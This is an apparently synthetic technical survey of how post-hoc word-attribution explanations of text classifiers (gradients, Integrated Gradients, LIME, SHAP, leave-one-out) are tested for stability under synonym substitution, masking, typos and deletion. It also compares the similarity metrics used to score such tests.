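# Robustness of post-hoc explanations of text models under masking, synonym substitution and word deletion

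## What post-hoc explanations of text models are, and two ways to test them by editing the text

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained model gave a particular output, produced afterwards and without changing the model. For text models, it is usually a score for each input word, with high scores for words that pushed the model towards its output. Developers use these explanations to find faults in a model, and users use them to help decide whether to trust an output. Researchers have no correct explanation of a neural network's decision to compare against, so they test explanations indirectly. In many tests, they edit the text by masking a word, replacing it with a synonym or deleting it, then check how the explanation or the prediction changes.

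An attribution is an explanation that gives each word in a text a number for its influence on the text's label. The method that produces the numbers is called the explainer. A positive number means that the word supported the label, and a negative one means that it counted against it. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "a gorgeous, high-spirited musical", a fragment of a film review. The paper's model is a version of RoBERTa, an encoder model (one that reads a whole text in order to label it), and it sorts review sentences into positive and negative. The label here is positive. With invented figures, the attribution might be 0.02 for "a", 0.61 for "gorgeous", 0.30 for "high-spirited" and −0.04 for "musical".

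### How the explainers compute their scores

A network cannot work on words directly. It first turns each word into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and everything after that is arithmetic. Gradient saliency measures how fast the output would change if those numbers moved slightly. In the notation of Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, the score of word *i* is

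$$A_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left| \frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial X_{ji}} \right|$$

where *X* holds the embeddings, *d* is the length of each one and *f* is the model's output for the label in question. This is cheap, but the absolute values throw away the sign, and the method fails where the output has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* gets no credit, although raising it from 0 is what took the output to 1. A classifier that is already almost certain of its label can sit on the same kind of plateau.

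Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along the whole way from an uninformative starting point, the baseline, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline *x'* of all-zero embeddings. In the flat example, the method gives *x* a score of 1 because the path crosses the slope before it reaches the plateau. The scores always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 gradient computations approximates the integral. A word's score is the sum of the scores for the entries of its embedding.

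Attention weights require no extra computation in the many networks that already use them. An attention layer gives each position in the text a weight, with the weights summing to one, and passes on the weighted average of the network's internal vectors. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether a large weight indicates importance in recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. In one negative film review, the model put heavy weight on "waste", but when they substituted weights that favoured "was", the output stayed at 0.01. Over a large set of film reviews, the attention ranking of words had a correlation of about 0.37 with the gradient ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that skips the recurrent step. This difference suggests that the recurrent step is one cause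 of the weaker correlation, because the internal vector at "was" already carries information from neighbouring words, so a weight on that position does not apply to that word alone. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained classifiers and reached the milder conclusion that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe guide to it.

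Leave-one-out needs no access to the network's insides. The explainer deletes one word, runs the model again and records the drop in confidence. As *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) defines it, the score of word *i* is

$$g(w_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

where *x*₋ᵢ is the text without that word. A text of *n* words costs *n* + 1 model calls. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied a variant to film-review sentences, measuring the change in the model's support for the correct label and not for whichever label it predicted. "Masterpiece" headed the list for their best model. Some scores came out negative. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", the word "bonehead" scored −0.82, which means that the model did better without it. Negative scores of this kind turned out to be useful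 for finding what confuses a model, such as a word of abuse that a reviewer means as praise.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, deletes many words at once. It makes thousands of copies of the text with random words missing, gets the model's output for each copy, and fits a linear model *g* that predicts those outputs from which words are present. The fit minimises

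$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where *z* is a damaged copy, *z'* is its list of present and absent words, and π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. A cap on the number of words keeps the result readable, and the fitted coefficients are the scores. Because the deletions are random, the result depends on how many copies the explainer draws. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, left both text and model alone and varied only that number, between 1,000 and 7,000. Compared with the explanation from the default of 5,000 copies, average similarity was 71.5% on film reviews and 82% to 84% on two other datasets.

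SHAP takes its formula from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it together. With *F* for the set of words and *v*(*S*) for the model's output when only the words in *S* are present, word *i* receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

This amounts to adding the words one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change that word *i* makes when it is added. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that no other additive scoring has all three of these properties: the scores account for the whole output, an absent word scores zero, and a word's score never falls when its contribution grows. Calculating the scores exactly takes a lot of computation, since a sentence of 19 words has 524,288 subsets. Lundberg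 and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore samples subsets and fits a linear model, as LIME does, with weights they derived so that the regression recovers the Shapley values.

A made-up classifier shows how much scores can differ under these definitions. Suppose it gives the film review a 0.9 probability of being positive whenever "gorgeous" or "high-spirited" is present, and 0.5 when both are missing. Leave-one-out scores every word at zero, because deleting either adjective alone leaves the probability at 0.9. The Shapley value gives each adjective 0.2, so together they account for the rise from 0.5 to 0.9. LIME without its cap on words also gives each adjective 0.2 if it weights all copies equally, but the scores shrink towards zero as it puts more weight on copies that lack only one word. The arithmetic is correct in each case, and the scores differ because of choices in how to define them. Sarpong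 and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method rests on such choices. They cite measurements by Krishna and colleagues over six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP all edit the text to produce an explanation. Their scores therefore depend on how the model responds to fragments such as "a musical" or "gorgeous" on its own, which may be unlike anything in its training data, and on whether an "absent" word is deleted, masked or replaced with filler. A tester who edits the text to check the explanation relies on similar responses again. The problem remains with newer systems, because researchers have adapted these explainers to decoder models, which generate text token by token, as Sun (2026) describes in *Enhancing Understanding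 of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

### The stability test and the removal test

Two quite different tests go under names like "perturbation" and "robustness".

In the stability test, the tester changes the text in a way that should not matter, computes the explanation again and compares it with the first one. Atmakuri and colleagues turn "gorgeous" into "resplendent". The label remains positive and a reader takes the same meaning from the sentence, so the new explanation ought to resemble the old one, with "resplendent" in the place of "gorgeous". Ivankay and colleagues write the quantity as

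$$r = 1 - \max_{\tilde{s}}\; d\bigl[A(\tilde{s}),\, A(s)\bigr]$$

where *s* is the original text, *A* its attribution, *d* a measure of distance between attributions, and the edited text *s̃* ranges over close variants that keep the predicted label. The maximum makes this a worst-case measure, which calls for a search. A tester interested in everyday noise would average over random edits.

The removal test computes the explanation once, then deletes the highest-scoring words and checks how the prediction changes. If the label depended on "gorgeous" and "high-spirited", the model's confidence should fall without them. Two scores are commonly used: comprehensiveness measures the fall in confidence when the marked words are removed, and sufficiency measures the fall when only those words are kept. In the made-up classifier above, deleting both adjectives lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5,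 so their leave-one-out scores of zero are a poor guide to the pair's combined effect.

The stability test measures how much the explanation changes when the prediction stays the same, while the removal test uses a fixed explanation to choose which words to remove and measures how much the prediction changes. The tests also rest on different assumptions, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. The stability test assumes that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. The removal test assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. The two-adjective classifier violates this independence assumption, as real language often does.

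### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the text is edited without altering its meaning or the model's prediction. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the model relied on. Plausibility is how well it agrees with the words that people would pick. Most users assume that explanations are faithful, but faithfulness is the hardest of the three to define and measure because the model's reasoning can't be observed. Most work defines it informally or through particular tests, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes. Plausibility is easier to measure, because annotators can mark the words they consider relevant and a tester can count the overlap with the explanation.

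An explanation can be perfectly stable and still be wrong. For example, an explainer could work without using the model at all, by marking every word that appears in a list of terms of praise. In the film review it would mark "gorgeous" and "high-spirited", and after the substitution it would mark "resplendent" and "high-spirited". Most readers would approve of both explanations. But both would be wrong if the model had learned in training that musicals get good reviews and was responding only to "musical". The explainer would still get a perfect score on the stability test. It would fail the removal test, because deleting the praise words would not change the prediction.

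Conversely, an explanation can be informative because it looks absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which were left over from message headers. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. An annotator would never have chosen these words, but they point to a real flaw in the data.

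The two standards are easy to confuse. Atmakuri and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to "I am not unhappy", which the model labels positive, and object that "not" gets too little weight given its importance to the prediction. The word is clearly important to the meaning of the English sentence, but the model may not have used it. Deleting "not" and running the model on "I am unhappy" would help show whether it did. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement, and illustrate why with a fictional system. Its heat map marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would do better with the heat map because marked punctuation would warn them of errors, but they would learn nothing about how the model decides.

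The link between stability and faithfulness is more contentious. Under the assumption as Jacovi and Goldberg describe it, an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. Ivankay and colleagues reason the same way about explanations that small edits can overturn. This reasoning at best makes instability evidence against an explainer, and the word-list explainer shows that stability is not evidence in favour of one. Even instability doesn't always mean that an explainer is unfaithful. *ExSum* (2022) describes a decision tree whose first split separates a value of 2.99 from one of 3.01. Two inputs that differ only in that value go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features, and a correct explanation has to differ between them.

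### From images to text

The stability test came from work on images. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for changes, too slight for a person to notice, that would keep the label but alter the explanation as much as possible. They found such changes for gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and the related method DeepLIFT, though Integrated Gradients was the most robust. In a picture of a trailer truck, they moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it. Random noise also altered the explanations. When they shifted every pixel up or down at random by 8 units of intensity, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. They explain that a small step δ changes the gradient by roughly *H*δ, where *H* is the matrix of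 the output's second derivatives, so a tiny step can change the explanation greatly wherever the output surface bends sharply. They also warned that these results do not show that the explanation methods are broken, since the network's own sensitivity may have changed.

A year later Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned the idea into a number. Writing *E* for the explanation, they looked for the largest value of

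$$\frac{\lVert E(x) - E(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

over inputs *x'* within a small distance of *x*. A high value means that a slight move in the input produced a big move in the explanation. For one photograph of a dog, they found an altered copy that the model classified with almost the same probability, 0.7307 against 0.7308, and for which gradient saliency gave a very different map. Overall, LIME and SHAP did worse than the gradient methods.

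That ratio has no obvious counterpart for text, because there is no natural distance between words such as "gorgeous" and "resplendent" to put in the denominator. A tester could shift the embedding of "gorgeous" slightly, but the result would probably match no word, so nobody could type it. The smallest edit a person can make is to change a character or a word, and a reader can see either. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola doubted that their measure suited discrete inputs and proposed comparing neighbouring examples from the test data instead.

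Researchers therefore require an edited text to keep its meaning, rather than requiring the change to be invisible, as they do with images. Software has to check whether the meaning is preserved. Burger and colleagues accept an edited document only if an automatic similarity score stays above a threshold, and they limit how many words may change; Atmakuri and colleagues generally stop at 30% of the words in a sentence. The source of the synonyms also matters. When Atmakuri and colleagues drew them from WordNet, a lexical database, "last year's taxes" became "endure year's taxes", because the database also lists "last" as a verb. If the explanation changes after such an edit, the explainer may not be at fault. Even a good synonym makes the two explanations harder to compare. When "resplendent" replaces "gorgeous", each word has a score in only one explanation, so the tester has to decide which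 scores to compare.

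## How the change in an explanation is scored

A formula scores the change in an explanation by comparing the explanation of the original text with that of the edited text. The choice of formula can decide the outcome. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, changed two words in a patient's account of heartburn, turning one "lot" into "lots" and "vomit" into "puked". They compared LIME's explanations before and after the edit using nine similarity measures, each of which gives 1 for identical explanations. The scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.90.

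### Comparing the numbers

Suppose that the tester has already paired each word in the original text with a word in the edited one. Let *u*ᵢ be the score of word *i* before the edit and *v*ᵢ its score afterwards. Cosine similarity treats the two lists of scores as arrows and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity does not depend on the overall size of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Because large scores dominate the sums, it also changes little when smaller scores change, even if the words with those scores rank near the top of the list. *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, a 2026 study of intrusion detectors for computer networks, found a cosine of 0.997 for a model whose five top-ranked inputs had a median overlap of only 0.667. Replacing one of the five inputs produces that overlap.

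Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's average:

$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)(v_i-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^2}}$$

Adding a constant to every score therefore makes no difference either. Large scores still dominate.

### Comparing the order

Rank correlations discard the numbers and keep only the order. Spearman's correlation uses the gap between each word's rank before the edit, *R*ᵢ, and its rank afterwards, *R*ᵢ′. Kendall's looks at every pair of words and counts the pairs that stay in the same order, *C*, and the pairs that swap, *D*. With *n* words and no ties,

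$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (R_i - R'_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Both coefficients run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. Spearman's squares each word's change in rank, so one word that moves many places lowers the score more than several that each move one place.

Neither measure accounts for the size of the gap between scores, so a lead of 0.5 counts the same as a lead of 0.001. Both also ignore where in the list a swap happens. Burger and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that, in a list of 26 words, swapping the first two changes the result as much as swapping the last two, although most users look only at the first few. A ranking can also lose the sign of the scores. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks inputs by absolute score, so a word can go from supporting the label to opposing it without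 changing place.

Spearman's footrule, a related score, adds up how many places each word moves between the two lists. Like rank correlations, it requires both lists to contain the same words. Burger, Walter and Le suggest adding a penalty of half the list's length for each missing word.

### Comparing the top words

Top-*k* overlap, or the Jaccard index, compares the *k* highest-ranked words before the edit, *A*ₖ, with the *k* highest-ranked afterwards, *B*ₖ:

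$$J_k = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{|A_k \cup B_k|}$$

The top-*k* score depends only on which words are in the top *k*, not on how those words or the remaining ones are ordered. A word that drops from fifth to sixth place therefore changes the top-five score as much as one that drops from first to last.

The flip rate looks only at the top word. Over *N* texts, with *x̃* for the edited version of *x*, it is

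$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\mathrm{top}(x_i) \neq \mathrm{top}(\tilde x_i)\bigr]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the top word has changed and 0 if not. This is easy to explain to an auditor and suits an interface that highlights a single word. Its drawback is that two words scoring 0.301 and 0.300 can change places and produce a complete flip.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO), which comes from research on search engines, is a compromise. It computes the overlap at every depth and gives less weight to each further step down the list. If *A*₍d₎ is the share of the top *d* words that the two lists have in common, then for lists of *k* words

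$$\mathrm{RBO} = A_{(k)}\,p^k + (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{d-1} A_{(d)}$$

The first term is based on the assumption that the overlap at the bottom would continue if the lists were longer. Without it, two identical four-word lists would score only 0.34 at *p* = 0.9. The tester picks *p*, between 0 and 1, and a lower value puts more weight on the top of the lists. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, describe values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 as modelling a reader who compares 5, 10 or 20 items on average. In their 2023 experiments, Burger and colleagues set *p* to 0.75 for film reviews, which puts 90% of the weight on the top five words, and to 0.32 for tweets, which puts 95% on the top two.

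RBO can handle words that appear in only one list and lists of unequal length. But its weights come from *p*, not from the explainer's scores, so it too ignores whether a word outscores the next by a lot or a little. Because the tester chooses *p*, an RBO score means little unless *p* is reported with it.

### One substitution, several verdicts

In an invented example, "resplendent" replaces "gorgeous" in the earlier film review. The score is 0.61 for "gorgeous" before the edit and 0.58 for "resplendent" after it. The score for "high-spirited" changes from 0.30 to 0.33, for "musical" from −0.04 to −0.03, and for "a" from 0.02 to 0.01. The new adjective has the same rank as the old one and nearly the same score, and a reader would call the explanations the same.

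Strict matching treats "gorgeous" and "resplendent" as unrelated words. In the middle column below, each scores zero in the text where it does not occur, so the first four scores cover five words in all. The right-hand column treats the two as a pair. Words are ranked by absolute score.

| Score | Strict matching | Words paired |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.22 | 0.998 |
| Pearson | −0.20 | 0.997 |
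| Spearman | −0.60 | 1 |
| Kendall | −0.40 | 1 |
| Jaccard, top two words | 0.33 | 1 |
| Jaccard, all four words | 0.60 | 1 |
| RBO, *p* = 0.5 | 0.30 | 1 |
| RBO, *p* = 0.9 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Top word flips | yes | no |

A single change of spelling causes all the losses in the middle column. RBO loses most at low *p* because the unmatched word is at the top. Some testers compute rank correlations on the shared words alone, which would give 1 here. The correlation would also be 1 if "resplendent" had dropped to the bottom of the list, a change that a stability test ought to catch.

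### Giving credit for synonyms

Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, proposes a middle way between full credit and none. The edit itself shows which new word replaced which old one. A function Syn then rates each pair from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for the same word, and the Jaccard index becomes

$$J_W = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{Syn}(a_i, b_i)}{|A \cup B|}$$

where *b*ᵢ is the counterpart of *a*ᵢ. If Syn rates "gorgeous" and "resplendent" at 0.8, the four-word score rises from 0.60 to 3.8/5, or 0.76. Even a perfect synonym would reach only 0.80, because the denominator still counts both words. Burger therefore also gives a version that subtracts the number of replaced pairs from the denominator, and the result is then 3.8/4, or 0.95.

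To see how much this matters, Burger used the results of an automatic search for synonym substitutions that alter LIME's explanations. The model was DistilBERT, a small encoder, and the texts were tweets and descriptions of medical symptoms. The search made 50 attempts for each combination of score and threshold, and an attempt succeeded if it pushed the similarity below the threshold. Burger then recalculated the similarities with synonym credit. At a threshold of 50%, the success rates changed as follows.

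| Score | Tweets: before | Tweets: after | Symptoms: before | Symptoms: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 88% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| RBO, *p* = 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, *p* = 0.7 | 28% | 14% | 20% | 12% |
| RBO, *p* = 0.9 | 7% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| "Kendall" | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |

The uncorrected Jaccard index wrongly makes LIME look extremely fragile, since most of the recorded successes depended on counting synonyms as different words. LIME's apparent near-immunity after the correction is also doubtful, because the search used the uncorrected score and stopped once that score crossed the threshold. Successful attacks on the tweets ended at an average Jaccard similarity of 0.46, just under the threshold of 0.50, and synonym credit raised the average to 0.61. A search guided by the corrected score would have continued and might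 have found more successful attacks. Burger did not run one because it would have taken over a month of extra computation. Burger argues that the reported reductions are if anything understated, but they could as easily be overstated because the search stopped early.

The source of the synonym ratings also matters. Burger's main results rate two words by the angle between their GloVe embeddings, which were learned from tweets. This method gives high ratings, and Burger expects even "good" and "frog" to score above zero. Using WordNet as a strict thesaurus, where two words either are synonyms or are not, lowered the average Jaccard success rate on tweets from 54% to 34%, while using GloVe lowered it to 1%. Burger concludes that the choice of source is not particularly important, which holds for most of the scores but hardly for Jaccard.

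The corrected footrule has another problem. It divides the number of places a word has moved in the ranking by its synonym rating, so a replacement that stays in the same place adds no distance even if it is a poor synonym. This may account for some of the collapse in the footrule's success rates.

The formula Burger prints for the "Kendall" row counts the positions where the two lists have different words, not the number of swapped pairs. In one example, a patient complains of a rash, and LIME's top seven words begin with "rash", "body" before the edit and "body", "rash" after it. Four of the seven words appear in both lists, but no position has the same word in both, so the similarity is 0. The usual Kendall correlation, computed on the four shared words, is 0.67. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate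 Models*. They blame the near-total success rates on LIME's own instability and call the measure useless for this purpose. The formula must be partly responsible for those rates, and their verdict does not apply to the usual Kendall correlation.

### When a deletion shifts the words

Deletions cause a similar problem in the text itself. If a tester deletes "a" from "a gorgeous, high-spirited musical", then "gorgeous" moves from position 2 to position 1. Software that stores the top word as a position will report a flip, although the top word is "gorgeous" both times. It can also miss a real flip. If "high-spirited" overtakes "gorgeous" after the deletion, the top word is still at position 2, where "gorgeous" used to be, so the software reports no change.

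In long texts, false flips of this kind can far outnumber the real ones. Suppose a tester deletes 11 words at random from a 230-word review whose top word is in the middle. The chance that at least one of the 11 came before the top word is above 99.9%. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a flip-rate formula that compares positions, and describes no step for matching positions in the edited text to those in the original.

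The solution is to record where each word in the edited text stood in the original, and to use that record to compare words. Matching words by spelling is simpler, but it fails when a word occurs twice or when the edit turns one word into another that is already present. LIME for text usually treats all occurrences of a word as one item and deletes them together. In a tweet that Burger and colleagues used, replacing "think" with "thinking", which was already in the tweet, merged two items into one, and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first. Some of that rise may simply reflect the two words' combined influence.

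If the edit removes the top word, another word has to take its place. These cases provide no evidence about stability, so a tester should count them separately.

### Ties and near-ties

In most texts, a few words account for most of the prediction and the rest score close to zero. The order of the rest is largely accidental, but rank correlations give it full weight. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One hypothetical explainer gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other six words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06. A second gives "great" 0.80 and the others the same small scores in reverse. A reader would conclude from either explanation that "great" decided the prediction. Yet 15 of the 21 pairs of words have swapped order, so Kendall's correlation is −0.43, while Pearson's is 0.99.

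Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson for this reason. They compared different explainers rather than explanations before and after an edit, but the arithmetic is the same. Average agreement between Integrated Gradients and a Shapley-based variant of it, on a recurrent network's predictions for film reviews, was 0.68 by Kendall and 0.94 by Pearson. They take the higher figures as better estimates, but higher agreement is not necessarily more accurate. Pearson also has the reverse weakness, because one dominant word can keep it near 1 however much the scores of the other words change. The 0.99 is therefore no help to a user who wants to know the second most important word.

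Exact ties are common with leave-one-out. In the made-up two-adjective classifier, all four words score zero, so there is no top word. Software will still return one, and a common rule, which Zhang and colleagues give as their example, is to take the leftmost. "A" is then the top word both before and after "resplendent" replaces "gorgeous", so the explanation appears perfectly stable although it contains no information.

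Corsi and Urbano measured how tie-breaking rules affect the similarity computed between search-engine rankings. Breaking ties by a fixed criterion, such as a document's identification number, inflates similarity because it puts tied items in the same order in both lists. Breaking them at random adds noise. The choice between the two rules changed rank-biased overlap (RBO) enough to show at the usual two decimal places in 10% of comparisons between real rankings and 66% of those between synthetic ones.

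They set out better treatments, and the simplest to apply is a version of Kendall's correlation called τ_b:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{P_u P_v}}$$

*P*ᵤ is the number of word pairs with different scores in the first explanation, and *P*ᵥ is the number in the second. A pair that is tied in both explanations does not affect τ_b. If a tester rounds the film-review scores to one decimal place, "musical" and "a" both become zero before and after the edit, and the five remaining pairs give a τ_b of 1. If the two words are tied in only one of the explanations, τ_b is 0.91. When all the words are tied, τ_b is undefined, which describes the leave-one-out case more accurately than a flip rate of zero. Corsi and Urbano derive a version of RBO on the same principle, for comparisons where neither list is the reference.

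Another approach is to work out how much of the ranking to compare. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) defines a number *k* for each explanation, based on how many of the top-ranked inputs can be reliably distinguished from one another. Measuring the overlap between top-five lists makes little sense for an explanation in which only the first two words can be distinguished this way.

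### LIME's variation with no edit at all

Some explainers give different answers for the same text each time they are run. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that LIME makes new random deletions on every run. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but it still comes from just one of many possible draws.

In 2023, Burger and colleagues varied only the number of copies, using BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and found that the effect depended on the kind of text. Mean similarity to the default explanation was 82.0% for tweets (average length 11 words, lowest similarity 75.5%), 84.0% for symptom descriptions (29 words, lowest 72.9%) and 71.5% for film reviews (230 words, lowest 67.3%). They suggest that longer texts did worse because the linear model has more words to weigh and so needs more copies. The variation levelled off as the number of copies grew, but with fewer than 4,000 copies, even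 slight differences in the number produced considerably different explanations for film reviews. They argue from this that Sinha and colleagues greatly overestimated LIME's instability in a 2021 attack that used 500 copies.

These figures set a noise floor, so a similarity of 71% between the explanations of an original film review and an edited one is no evidence that the edit affected the explanation. For DistilBERT on film reviews, Burger and colleagues found that 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five when they reran LIME on unedited text. When they also replaced random words with near neighbours in meaning, 84% stayed. Without the result for unedited text, a tester would have blamed the random edits for the 16% loss.

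Sampled Shapley values also vary between runs. In text classification, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found an average Spearman correlation of 0.16 between runs with different random seeds, using 25 to 200 samples per explanation. Leave-one-out and gradient saliency involve no sampling, so their noise floor is zero on a model that always returns the same output for the same text. A raw comparison between LIME and leave-one-out therefore penalises LIME for its sampling noise as well as for any sensitivity to the edit.

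### Repeat runs, matched words and an unchanged prediction

Varying the number of copies, as Burger and colleagues did, mixes two effects, since a smaller sample is noisier and every new sample is also a new draw. To isolate the second, a tester can hold the number fixed and run the explainer *R* times on the same text. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on images of documents, averages Spearman's correlation over all pairs of runs:

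$$\mathrm{Consistency} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b} \rho\bigl(\xi^{(a)},\, \xi^{(b)}\bigr)$$

where ξ⁽ᵃ⁾ is the explanation from run *a*. The same average between runs on the original and runs on the edited text gives a figure to set against it. If repeat runs agree at 0.72 and the edited text's explanations agree with the original's at 0.70, the edit accounts for a drop of 0.02. The tester has to use the same score for both, because each has its own noise floor. In 2024 Burger and colleagues kept their success thresholds at 60% or lower because values near 70% approach LIME's normal variation. That margin may be ample for RBO and far too small for a count of mismatched places. Repeat runs are also expensive: five runs on each text, with 5,000 copies per run, take 50,000 model calls for a single pair.

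Both averages depend on comparing the right words, so the tester needs to record which words in the changed text correspond to which words in the original before computing any score. For substitutions, reporting the result under both strict matching and pairing is useful, because the difference shows how much of the apparent change is only a change of spelling.

The prediction must also stay the same. If an edit turns a positive label into a negative one, the explanation should change, and counting that as instability would penalise an accurate explainer. Zhang and colleagues therefore report a second flip rate for texts whose label stays the same after the edit. Checking only the label is still loose, because a review can go from 95% positive to 55% positive and keep its label, and a faithful explanation would probably have to change too. A stricter test limits how far the probability may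 move and includes a count of the texts excluded, since those that remain are the ones on which the model's predictions changed least.

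## Random edits that imitate everyday noise

People mistype words, leave them out, put them in an odd order and say the same thing in several ways. To find out whether explanations survive this sort of noise, a tester draws edits at random and averages the results instead of searching for the most damaging edit. If *Q* is the rule that generates the edits, average stability is

$$\bar r = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde s \sim Q}\; d\bigl[A(\tilde s),\, A(s)\bigr]$$

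where *A* is the attribution and *d* the distance between two attributions, as in the worst-case formula. If *d* is 1 when the top word changes and 0 when it does not, this is one minus the flip rate. The result depends on *Q* as well as on the explainer and the model, and testers have chosen very different rules.

### Typos, shuffling and back-translation

Software imitates typos by swapping neighbouring characters, deleting characters or substituting a letter from the next key. The tester sets the share of characters to change, and even a share that sounds small can garble the text. "A gorgeous, high-spirited musical" has 33 characters. Deleting 20% of them removes six, which might leave "A gorgos, hih-sprted muscal". At that rate, a five-letter word has only about a one-in-three chance of keeping all its letters. Language models read text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of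 words, so a misspelt word is usually split into unfamiliar fragments.

Local shuffling reorders words within a short window. Back-translation translates the text into another language and back into English, which can change vocabulary and word order throughout. How much the text changes depends on the translation software and the original text, so the tester cannot set the amount as a percentage.

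Word-level edits can leave short texts unchanged. For example, 5% of a 15-word sentence is less than one word, which becomes zero if the software rounds down. A tester who includes the unchanged sentence in the average records its explanation as perfectly stable.

Two edits with the same name can also differ greatly in strength. *perturber* (2026) describes a service offering 68 standard text edits and warns that differences in implementation make robustness figures hard to compare across studies. Its realistic typos lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points over 1,172 test items. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapping letters at a severity of 10% lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 69.8% to 42.0%. The tasks and models also differ, so the edits explain only part of the gap, but a claim that a model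 is robust to typos is hard to interpret without knowing how the typos were generated.

### Seven kinds of noise on five small models

In 2024, researchers ran an experiment on five models small enough that gradient explainers needed little compute. Three were encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with 110 to 125 million parameters) and two were decoders (GPT-2 and OPT, with about 350 million). The researchers trained each model to classify film-review sentences, tweets, and posts that might contain hate speech.

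The seven kinds of noise were synonyms, swapped characters, inserted characters, neighbouring-key typos, "leetspeak" (digits in place of similar-looking letters), a mask token and an unknown-word token. The researchers changed between 5% and 95% of each text. They either chose words at random, started with those that human annotators had marked as relevant, or started with those that had the largest gradients.

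Masking reduced accuracy and the explanations' agreement with the annotators the most, while synonyms and neighbouring-key typos reduced them the least. Accuracy fell further when the human-marked words were edited first than when words were edited in gradient order or at random. The gradient order lowered accuracy more than random choice, but the difference was significant only at the 5% level. The researchers took the larger drop from editing human-marked words first as a sign that the annotators had marked words the models relied on.

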